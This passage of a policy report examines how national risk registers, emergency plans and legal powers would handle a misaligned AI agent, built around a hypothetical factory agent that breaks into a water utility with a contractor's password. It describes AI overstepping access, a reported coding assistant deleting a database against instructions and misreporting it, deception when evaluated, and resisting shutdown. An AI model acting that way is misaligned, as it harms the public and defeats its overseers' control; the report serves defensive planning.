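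Estimating likelihood from past incidents is difficult for AI because the systems change. Incidents involving last year's models may be a poor guide to models with different training and abilities, whereas last century's hurricanes are a fair guide to next year's. UK officials assess non-malicious risks over five years, which could cover several generations of models. A longer record would help less than it does for floods, because the oldest entries would describe systems no longer in use.

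The procedure for attackers doesn't require a long record, but it does require an adversary whose intent analysts can study. Analysts can intercept a terrorist group's messages and may find informants among its members, whereas the best evidence about the factory's agent is in logs and test results held by the firm and the developer. Capability is easier to judge than intent, because engineers can give an AI system a set of locked accounts and see how many it opens.

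Intent also affects which targets analysts worry about. DHS notes that when people choose whether to cause an event, its probability may depend on its consequences. Terrorists who want to cause casualties are more likely to attack a crowded station than an empty one. The factory's agent did not intend to cause the outage, so analysts who ranked targets by the harm an attack would do might overlook an obscure control system that happened to be useful to the agent.

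For AI agents, it may be better to estimate the rate of attempts from exposure. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each meet 100 obstacles a year that they could get past by breaking into another system, and they try to break in once in every million cases. That would produce one attempt a year on average. If 9 percent of attempts succeed, a successful intrusion would occur about every 11 years, compared with every 33 years at 3 percent.

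This calculation resembles the one for equipment failures, even though each intrusion would look like an attack. But ageing pumps do not usually all become unreliable at once, whereas the one-in-a-million rate could change suddenly for every copy, because the copies share the same training and a single update could alter them all.

### The older dispute about terrorists

Some of these problems had already come up when DHS applied probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism. Engineers developed the method, which includes fault trees, for complex systems such as nuclear reactors. In its 2010 review, the National Research Council accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but objected to simply multiplying them for terrorism. Attackers can switch targets, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat. The Council judged DHS's models for natural hazards to be near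 the state of the art, but found none of DHS's other risk methods yet adequate for supporting decisions.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) responded to a claim Ezell and colleagues had made a year earlier, that there was "no fundamental difference" between conditioning probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox imagined a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work, and carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker knew it. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, the ranking turns out to be right even if the analysis behind it was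 poor.

Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, as another of their examples shows. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Without defences, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, reducing the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it, reducing the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Under the usual analysis, the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender should spend everything on defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, and switches to plan A if it won't. Defending only against plan B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

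The gain is modest and the numbers are invented, but the example matters for AI because an agent can sometimes gather information with little effort. The factory's agent could search thousands of files for working passwords before touching any pump. If the utility kept its risk assessment on a network the agent could reach, the agent could use the assessment too.

Brown and Cox also showed how pooled records can mislead. In their invented data, type B attacks succeed more often than type A attacks for both elite attackers (91 percent against 50 percent) and ordinary attackers (10 percent against 5 percent). But across both groups combined, type A succeeds 46 percent of the time and type B only 11 percent, because the elite attackers mostly used type A. The totals therefore make type A look like the greater weakness. A database that mixes incidents involving weak and strong AI models could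 mislead a planner in the same way.

One defence of the older method is that good intelligence analysts already allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that asking them to do so may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. This seems too strong as a general rule. Their examples prove that an estimate can mislead, but not how often it does, and an official with a limited budget has to judge which attacks are more likely. Their practical advice is better. They recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits the evidence, choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case, and doing more to help infrastructure withstand and recover from disruption. A utility could follow that advice without knowing what an AI agent intends.

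### Modelling an opponent whose aims are unknown

The National Research Council recommended that DHS explore alternatives to fixed attack probabilities, including game theory and Bayesian models that analysts update as they observe behaviour. Analysts using ordinary game theory look for an equilibrium in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. They usually assume each side knows the other's aims, which is unrealistic for terrorists and even less realistic for an AI agent with a goal its developers did not intend.

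Adversarial risk analysis, which Insua and colleagues proposed in 2009, drops that assumption. The analyst takes the defender's side and treats the opponent's aims and beliefs as uncertain. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) also treats how the opponent makes decisions as uncertain. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to employees who turn against their employer, and presents it as a remedy for the weaknesses of both game theory and conventional risk analysis.

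*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes how the calculation works. The defender writes down the attacker's decision problem but uses probability distributions for the values and beliefs that nobody on the defending side knows. A computer then draws one possible attacker at a time from those distributions and works out which action that attacker would prefer. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is the defender's estimate of its probability. In symbols, for an action *a* and a defence *d*:

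p(*a* | *d*) = Pr[*a* maximises the attacker's expected utility, given *d*]

The defender repeats this for each possible defence and chooses the one with the best expected result.

Suppose a utility simulates 1,000 AI agents with slightly different goals. While old passwords are still active, breaking in is the best action for 200 of them. After the utility cancels the passwords, breaking in is best for only 80, but another 70 do best by sending a contractor a false request for access. Expected attempts therefore fall from 200 to 150. An analyst who ignored the change of method would have counted a fall to 80.

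This is the most promising existing method for an agent that adapts, and it does not require the agent to have a mind. The cybersecurity framework also models an unintentional physical threat and a deliberate cyber attack together, so planners do not need to calculate hazards and threats separately.

Choosing the distributions is difficult because analysts have little to base them on for a misaligned agent. Developers who knew about its unintended goal would presumably have tried to remove it. A model that assumes consistent preferences may also fail if the agent behaves erratically.

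Analysts can copy an AI agent and run it thousands of times in a simulated water utility, which they cannot do with a terrorist, but the agent may behave differently in a test. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes work in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. A reassuring result could therefore mean either that the agent is safe or that it recognised the simulation.

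### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to study how control could fail without first estimating how likely that is. STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP, in which accidents happen when controls no longer keep a system within safe limits. This can happen even if every part works as designed. A "hazard" in STPA is a dangerous state of the system, such as pumps running outside their limits, whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent caused it. Engineers can therefore begin the analysis without deciding whether the agent is a hazard or a threat in the emergency planner's sense.

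Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI. It has four steps, which the factory's agent can illustrate:

1. Engineers identify the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Here the loss is the town's water supply.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to what and what information comes back. The factory's managers supervise the agent, and the utility's engineers control the pumps.
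3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command may be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. A manager who shuts the agent down only after the pumps have tripped has acted too late.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen.

Barrett and colleagues' main contribution is a set of prompts for the last step. Some concern the AI system, which may comply with commands only when they do not interfere with its goals, behave well during testing and differently afterwards, or treat a genuine operator as an impostor. Others concern people. A company may depend on the system too heavily to switch it off, or relax its safeguards because nothing has gone wrong yet. Including both kinds is a strength, because the water outage required a contractor's carelessness as well as an agent that kept coming back.

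Evidence that the method works for AI is still limited. Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. They found the prompts straightforward to apply but did not compare the results with those of another method. They cite a separate study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

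They also limited their work to a simple arrangement in which a person controls a system containing AI, leaving out interactions between several AI agents and interference from outside agents. The factory could use their prompts because it operates the agent, but the utility could not rely on them because the agent is outside its system. The broader STPA method allows for a second controller trying to operate the same equipment, so an engineer could extend the analysis to cover the utility.

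None of the four steps produces a probability, either, so an official would still have nothing to put in a register's likelihood column. The list of causes also depends on what the engineers can think of. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, and they leave open whether their approach would work for AI systems far more capable than today's. An agent that is better than the engineers at finding routes into a control system could use one they had not listed.

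### Warning signs from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they try to anticipate a war. During the Cold War, American analysts watched for signs such as troop deployments and preparations for missile launches, a practice called indications and warning. An *indicator* is something analysts decide in advance to look for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. The US military defines an indication by what it reveals about an adversary's intentions, and an indicator by what it reveals about the adversary's intentions or capability.

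Tkeshelashvili and colleagues removed the adversary from the definitions. For them, an indicator is any behaviour of an AI system that could signal progress towards loss of control. They propose seven:

- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
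- goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that produced good results in training causes failure or harm in new situations
- drift, meaning a gradual loss of safe behaviour

Several of these are behaviours a human opponent might show, while drift is closer to wear in a machine. The change of definition therefore lets analysts track both kinds of behaviour without first classifying the system. However, some of the evidence fits the categories poorly. The report treats security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, but human programmers also write insecure code, and such flaws are weak evidence of whether people are losing control.

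The report combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in ordinary use or several research findings that agree, and level 3 means consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 means a fundamental failure of control. A shared scale like this could help officials agree beforehand how to respond at each level.

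The levels are hard to apply consistently. In one case in the report, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify deception, self-preservation and scheming, three of their indicators, in this incident. It fits the description of level 4, which includes three indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. But the incident was also isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. The scale does not make clear whether all the conditions for a level have to hold, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

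The usefulness of a warning sign also depends on how well it separates dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose that one AI system in 100 would escape control, and that 90 percent of those systems deceive their testers beforehand. If 60 percent of the safe systems also deceive their testers, observing deception raises the probability of escape from 1 percent to only about 1.5 percent. If just 5 percent of the safe systems do so, the probability rises to about 15 percent. Analysts of military warning can estimate such figures from the months before past wars. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still describe AI loss of control as hypothetical, so analysts have no comparable cases to study.

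The report acknowledges other weaknesses. Control could fail in ways that none of the seven indicators covers, and by level 4 the systems concerned may already be in wide use. AI systems also act faster than people can respond. At the water utility, the agent returned within an hour, which leaves a committee little time to agree on a warning level.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Officials can discuss this threshold for action without an exact estimate of likelihood. DHS's Lexicon includes break-even analysis, a way to calculate such thresholds. If separating the pump controls from other networks costs £1 million a year and an outage would cost £100 million, the work pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of an outage by one percentage point.

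Part of the reduction can come from dangers other than AI. The National Research Council thought a single model was more realistic for comparing protective measures than for adding up every risk, because one measure may reduce several dangers. If separating the networks cuts the chance of an outage caused by human intruders by 0.8 percentage points, it has to cut the chance of one caused by AI agents by only the remaining 0.2.

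## Where national risk registers and emergency plans place AI

A government can fail to plan for misaligned AI even if its documents mention AI. Officials may never have listed the danger, may have listed it under a heading that assumes the wrong kind of cause, such as cyber attack, or may have listed it accurately without deciding who would respond and how. Searching a register for "artificial intelligence" would detect only the first failure.

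### How Britain divides one loss of water

The UK's 2026 register contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios. Officials sometimes give the same consequence separate entries for different causes. The UK government's guide lists three entries for disruption to space-based services: deliberate disruption, accidents and severe space weather. A ship's navigator who loses the satellite signal has the same problem in all three cases, but separate entries make sense because a government can try to deter a hostile state and can ask satellite operators to take more care, but can do little about space weather except forecast it.

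The register has two entries for loss of water. Officials put water infrastructure failure in the same cell of the risk matrix as a pandemic, with a likelihood of 5–25 percent and a catastrophic impact. The new entry, for a cyber attack, has the same likelihood but only a moderate impact, which according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. In its scenario, a malicious actor gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, a large population loses its water supply, and recovery could take several months.

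Officials estimate the chance of a failure over five years but the chance of an attack over two, so the same 5–25 percent range works out at roughly 1–6 percent a year for the failure and 2.5–13 percent a year for the attack. Suppose analysts thought that AI agents had a 2 percent chance each year of causing a serious water outage. The risk would score four out of five if classed as a failure, because the chance over five years is about 10 percent, but three if classed as an attack, because the chance over two years is about 4 percent.

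The factory's AI agent, which broke into a water utility's control system to keep a production line running, could go under any of four headings in the British documents.

| Heading | Cause that officials have in mind | Fit with the factory's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Water infrastructure failure | Accidental damage and similar faults | Right consequence, but this fault comes back after the repair |
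| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | A malicious actor with destructive malware | Right way into the system, but no malice and no malware |
| Digital resilience failure | A widespread IT outage like that of July 2024 | Poor, since the utility's computers did what the agent told them |
| AI as a chronic risk | Long-running effects of AI on the economy, security and society | Right technology, but the outage was sudden |

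Most planners would probably choose the cyber attack entry, and it would serve them fairly well. The utility would isolate the control system, change its passwords and call in security specialists. But engineers who searched for malware would find none, because the agent had logged in with a contractor's real password and given the pumps ordinary commands. The infrastructure failure entry would be less useful on the first day but more useful the following week, when the main job is getting water to people.

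A scenario can be useful without matching an incident exactly. Officials choose one reasonable worst case to represent a group of similar events, so preparing for a hostile hacker may also prepare a utility for an attack by an AI agent. This works as long as the response to the listed case suits the unlisted one. A utility that expects criminals may plan to negotiate over a ransom or wait for the police to make arrests, and neither would stop the agent.

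### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that officials at the time described its risks as "spanning chronic and acute". Officials now class them as chronic, and the 2026 guide groups AI with long-running problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such problems. The government expected the usual estimates of probability and impact to work less well for them. It reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how each risk might affect others. The analysis describes each problem and where it might lead, but does not include the reasonable worst-case scenarios found in the main register. The measures it suggests are examples and may not be current policy.

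This approach suits many of the effects of AI. The analysis warns, for example, that automation could reduce income tax receipts, which would be serious but would not need an emergency response. The chapter on AI also covers biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud and energy use. It links AI to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and in those cases describes AI as something people use. Although a reader would look for misaligned AI in this chapter first, it acknowledges only that AI may advance faster than safety measures, and does not mention loss of control or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

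Officials can bring AI into the main register when they update it. At each update, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could appear in that risk or make it worse. Those who assess the risk of a cyber attack on water infrastructure could use this step to consider an attack by an AI agent that no one directed to attack. The government's public examples, however, are about human attackers. The guide mentions that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, spoke of new ways for criminals to attack.

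This evidence weakens the argument that the division between hazards and threats keeps AI out of emergency plans. In Britain, officials leave AI out of the main register because they class it as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. Deciding whether a misaligned agent is malicious would not move AI into that register.

The chronic label also doesn't suit how quickly AI is changing. In September 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the latest models were well ahead of this trend (Kanishka Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). If the doubling continued, such tasks would be about 28 times longer after two years and about 4,000 times longer after five. A projection that far ahead is unreliable, but it suggests that the two-year period officials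 use for attackers would suit AI agents better than the five-year period they use for accidents. Either would be better than no period at all. The government plans to publish its next analysis of chronic risks before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

### The separate AI risk register

The British government does cover loss of control of AI, but in a different register from the National Risk Register. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it. Jarvis (2026) replied for the office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had an AI risk register that already included loss-of-control scenarios. The next National Risk Register came out in July, and none of the new entries that the government describes in its guide concerns an AI system acting on its own.

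The AI risk register dates from 2023, when the science department set up a Central AI Risk Function to run it. According to written answers from 2024 by the ministers Saqib Bhatti, Feryal Clark and Lord Vallance, all headed *Artificial Intelligence*, the team assesses and monitors each risk and finds an owner for it in government, while the science department leads on measures that involve several departments. The House of Lords Library reports that the team works with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, to make loss of control less likely and less harmful.

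This arrangement helps planners because the people who keep the AI register specialise in the technology. Their job is to look for new risks continuously, which suits AI better than waiting for the next edition of the national register. They also do not need to decide whether a runaway agent is malicious before listing it. Jarvis described the register as covering the full spectrum of AI risks, so it can include misuse, accidents and anything in between.

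Officials score floods, pandemics and cyber attacks on the same scales so that planners can see which deserves attention first. The main drawback of recording a risk in a separate register is that planners can easily leave it out of this comparison, even if it has been assessed well.

Local planners lose more, because neither they nor water companies can rehearse a scenario they have not seen. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, which write risk registers for their own areas and would have to cope with 200,000 dry taps. They can read the public version of the national register. In an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the previous government promised to start publishing the AI register in spring 2024. In December 2024, under a new government, Vallance said only that ministers were considering how best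 to engage the public on AI risks.

The science department has also been broken up since Jarvis gave his answer. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from July 2026, states that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office and that the department's other work was divided among several ministries. It does not mention the AI risk register. In September, Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that ministers had still not decided where to put parts of the old department. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* continued to ask officials to share their AI risks with the science department's risk team. If the AI risk register moves to the Cabinet Office, which also runs the national risk register, the two could become easier to combine.

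A government can list a scenario without having a plan for it. Asked in March 2026 how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but named no plan, lead department or procedure. He gave the same answer, word for word, when asked that day how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. The answer contains no definition, although Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on one in a RAND study that the government had commissioned.

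A short parliamentary answer is weak evidence that no plan exists. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a later answer in March, in which the government added that the AI Security Institute shares its findings with departments to help them manage AI risks to critical infrastructure. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced new measures, so the March answers may be out of date. They do show that, seven months after RAND published its recommendations, a minister gave two answers without naming a plan or a definition.

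The registers and plans do not show that anyone was waiting for AI to be classed as a hazard or a threat before addressing it. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". According to the House of Lords Library, he said that AI may never "mean" harm but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do. MI5 exists to deal with human adversaries, yet its head was willing to take on a danger that might involve no intent.

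### Natural, technological and human-caused risks in the United States

FEMA asks states, cities and counties to assess their own risks. Its 2018 guidance divided hazards into natural, technological and human-caused, much the same three classes as in the 2011 national assessment. The factory's agent would have to count as a technological hazard, alongside dam failures, because the human-caused class covers only an adversary's intentional actions.

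Under FEMA's method, the label matters mostly at the beginning. A county chooses the dangers it is concerned about, describes a scenario for each, estimates the effects in standard terms such as the number of people who need shelter, and sets targets for what its services should be able to do. A county could add the factory's agent to its assessment this year, and its targets for delivering drinking water would be the same under any label. But it would have to borrow from its cyber attack scenario to set a target for locking the agent out.

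In an executive order of March 2025, President Trump gave officials 240 days, until that November, to develop a National Risk Register of "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and the people who use it. He wanted its figures to guide the intelligence agencies, private and state investment, and the federal budget. The order does not require officials to publish the register, so they could include AI in it without the public knowing.

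Read literally, the order's wording does not cover the agent, which is not natural and has no ill will towards the town. Officials could instead read "malign" as doctors use "malignant", to mean harmful and likely to spread. A register using that definition could include a runaway AI agent without attributing a motive to it. But an official working to a deadline will probably take "malign" to refer to hostile states and terrorists.

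An earlier law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, is easier to apply to misaligned AI. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA's administrator to assess dangers that could set back human civilisation. The Act listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe changes in the climate, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Misaligned AI fits the last item whether an official classifies the threat as intentional or accidental. RAND carried out the assessment for the government in 2024, and AI was one of its six subjects. The Act also called for federal plans to include a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe.

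Congress has therefore covered the largest AI dangers better than the smaller ones. An AI agent that cuts off one town's water is far too small a danger for the Act to cover, so county planners would have to think of it on their own. The Act also requires a new assessment only every ten years, which may be often enough for supervolcanoes but is a very long time in AI development.

### China's national plan

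China is the clearest example of a government including AI in its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The list covers areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level.

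The entry does not distinguish between hazard and threat, perhaps unintentionally, because of its language. The Chinese word *anquan*, usually translated as "security" in this phrase, also means safety. An official can therefore apply it both to an agent that goes wrong and to an attacker who tampers with one.

Officials may face the choice between hazard and threat again when an emergency occurs. Chinese law sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and incidents that threaten public order. Including AI on a monitoring list does not by itself assign it to any of these classes. The outage at the water utility would look like an accident in the first hour, but could become a police matter once investigators found that a person or an AI system had used a contractor's password.

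China has also gone beyond listing the danger. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines divide the work into four phases. Companies first try to prevent incidents and prepare for them, then watch for early signs of one, respond when it happens, and afterwards restore what it damaged. The committee adapted these phases from China's existing system for natural disasters and severe accidents.

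It is unclear how much the guidelines would help with a misaligned agent. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, which mostly suggest human attackers. The committee addressed the guidelines to companies that provide AI services, and recommended that they automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Such monitoring might catch the factory's agent while it was looking for passwords, but it would be of little use to the water utility, which does not run the agent and may not know that it exists.

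The same committee deals with loss of control in a separate, non-binding document, its AI Safety Governance Framework, and in 2025 made preventing it a governing principle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and that preparations for AI emergencies remain underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to testing for dangerous abilities and to adding particular safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. It is a sensible priority, but emergency services mostly need plans for responding once an emergency has begun, and China's national plan is not evidence that it has developed these for AI.

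Even so, the plan is evidence that governments can list misaligned AI before deciding what kind of danger it is. Chinese officials put AI on a national list that also includes earthquakes and data security, and wrote response guidelines within the year.

### The European Union, Singapore and Australia

The European Union addresses the subject most clearly in its regulation of AI companies rather than in its emergency planning. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four dangers that developers of the most capable models should manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; sophisticated cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Because loss of control is listed separately from cyber attacks, a developer can report on its own model without treating it as a hacker's tool.

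According to Zhang and colleagues, developers who follow the Code also estimate when their models might exceed the highest level of danger they have defined, so that authorities can plan ahead. This could give emergency planners a date to work with, which they usually lack with AI. However, the Code is voluntary and applies to developers. It includes no steps for a fire service or a water utility to take when the date arrives.

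Officials in Singapore have dealt with the matter under cybersecurity. In August 2026, after reports that OpenAI models had carried out cyber attacks autonomously, the member of parliament Lee Hui Ying asked how the government was assessing AI's growing cybersecurity risks. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), referred her to a minister's reply from three months earlier on cybersecurity risks that AI enables. The heading came partly from her question, and it is reasonable for defending networks, because a weak password lets in a human intruder and an AI agent alike. But it directs attention to the organisation under attack, while the people best placed to stop a misaligned agent are often those who built it or run it.

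The Strategist argues that Australia should follow China's example, and it sorts AI incidents into three categories that would suit a national plan. These are misuse by malicious actors, loss of human control, and unforeseen incidents, such as AI agents that interact unexpectedly and cause failures across connected systems. Its examples of loss of control include AI systems that manipulate financial markets, or that copy themselves and resist being shut down. The factory's agent did neither, and the firm could probably have switched it off at any time if it had known what the agent was doing. A plan written only for AI systems that escape their owners' control could therefore miss this agent.

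## Which agencies and legal powers would apply

Listing a danger is of little use unless someone has the job and the legal power to deal with it. Suppose the water utility in the factory example is American, and its engineers know only that an intruder keeps changing the pumping schedule.

### Who leads in the United States

Federal agencies divide the response to a serious cyber incident into three simultaneous jobs. President Barack Obama's directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gave each job a lead agency. The FBI leads threat response, which means investigating the intrusion, working out who was behind it and disrupting them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads asset response, which means helping the victim protect and restore its systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. If the victim is a water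 utility, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also takes part as the agency responsible for that sector.

None of these jobs includes delivering drinking water. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) covers only the cyber part of an incident. It leaves the effects on people and physical infrastructure to the ordinary arrangements for domestic emergencies, in which FEMA usually coordinates federal help. Officials can combine the groups handling the cyber and physical sides when an incident involves both, as this one does.

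The division still held in late 2026. After a run of technology outages that November, Matthews described the same three roles in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The 2016 plan was still the framework, and CISA's update remained a draft almost two years after its release. The agencies themselves are less stable. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts. Members of Congress have proposed changes ranging from giving FEMA cabinet rank to abolishing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

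The response can begin before anyone decides whether the agent is a hazard or a threat. A White House directive defined a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers computers, information or the infrastructure that computers control, whether or not there is a culprit. It opens by listing malfunction and human error as dangers alongside malicious activity. A cyber incident becomes "significant", and triggers the full federal response, if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as public health and safety. An outage affecting 200,000 people would probably qualify, whoever or whatever caused it.

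Agencies have started investigating before without first agreeing on whether the cause was a hazard or a threat. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people, the National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation and the FBI worked alongside it in case the cause was terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the investigation eventually traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank.

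A clear category does not guarantee clear leadership either. In October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. This was plainly an attack, but at a Senate hearing soon afterwards, Barbara Mikulski, a senator, still had to ask, "Who really is in charge" of decontamination. The head of the EPA answered that the new Office of Homeland Security had overall responsibility, but that local coordinators were in charge on site. Agencies may well argue about who leads the response to a misaligned AI agent, as they have about the response to human attackers.

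Asset response is for victims and threat response is for perpetrators, which leaves out the factory that runs the agent, because it is neither. Yet the most useful step would be to get the factory to switch the agent off. That job would probably fall to the FBI, which is responsible for tracing the intrusion, but its role was not written with this task in mind.

American oil spill law handles the question of intent better, because a federal coordinator can direct the clean-up, including work by the company whose oil it is, without first showing that anyone meant to spill it. But after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, complained that the top-down plan for oil spills conflicted with the bottom-up plan for other disasters. An AI incident that cut off water would raise the same difficulty, because the cyber response starts with federal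 agencies while the supply of bottled water starts with the town.

### What threat response presupposes

In its draft plan, CISA says that threat response should enable law enforcement to identify, pursue and prosecute the perpetrators, and that the government should degrade or destroy their capabilities. The FBI also helps to freeze and return stolen money. Most of these aims assume that the perpetrator is a person or an organisation. The police cannot arrest the factory's agent, and sanctions would not affect it because it owns nothing.

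As for negotiation, the utility could probably end the intrusion by restoring the factory's water pressure, since the agent would then have no reason to touch the pumps. This would resemble paying a ransom, but the agent never made a demand, so the engineers would have to work out its goal. Restoring the pressure would also take water from other customers in a dry week.

Investigators can do much of the practical work even when there is no culprit. They can trace the second account to the factory's network, preserve the logs, look for other utilities that the agent has entered and warn them. Attribution may even be more useful than usual, because it leads to people who can switch the agent off and have no wish to protect it. A manufacturer that learns its scheduling software has cut off a town will probably cooperate quickly, whereas a hostile intelligence service would deny involvement.

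That cooperation is likely but not certain. A manager might not believe the call, or might hesitate to stop a production line on a stranger's word. The firm may run dozens of agents and not know which one is responsible. The developer could have thousands of other customers running the same model, and none of the three federal roles includes deciding whether they should all stop using it.

Investigators would also find it hard to identify a crime. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". For some of its offences, prosecutors must show that the access was intentional but not that the damage was. A court can't convict the agent, because it is not a person, and nobody at the firm or the developer intended it to enter the utility. The contractor who left the password in a shared folder was careless,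 but carelessness doesn't meet the statute's requirement of intent.

British law has a similar limit. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who causes serious damage by an unauthorised act, such as disrupting a water supply, faces up to 14 years in prison. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the offender must know the act is unauthorised. As with the American statute, the police can still open an investigation, because an intrusion with somebody else's password looks like a crime until they know more.

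The firm's legal position would change once somebody told it what was happening. If a manager took the utility's call and left the agent running to meet a deadline, prosecutors could argue that the next intrusion was intentional. Courts have little experience of such arguments about AI agents, so the outcome is hard to predict. But a utility that calls the firm and keeps a record of the call improves its chance of getting the agent switched off, and its own legal position if the firm refuses.

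Deterrence does not work on an AI agent, but it can work on the people responsible for it. A firm that expects to pay damages if its agent disrupts a town's water supply has a reason to limit which networks its agents can reach. Civil courts can order compensation for negligence without proof that anyone meant harm, though usually long after the water supply is restored.

### Powers that depend on the cause

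The legal powers that officials might use differ in whether the cause matters and in what they provide.

| Power | What triggers it | Does the cause matter? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major disaster declaration (US) | A natural catastrophe, or any fire, flood or explosion | Yes | Extensive federal aid |
| Emergency declaration (US) | The President decides that a state needs federal help | No | More limited federal aid |
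| Significant incident declaration (US) | Serious harm from a cyber incident that available resources cannot handle | No | Technical help and money |
| Drinking water order (US) | A contaminant, or an intentional act designed to disrupt supply | Yes | Binding orders from the EPA |
| Computer-crime charges (US and UK) | A person's intentional or knowing unauthorised act | Yes | Arrest and trial |
| Emergency regulations (UK) | Serious damage to welfare, the environment or security that existing law cannot deal with | Mostly no | Temporary binding rules |

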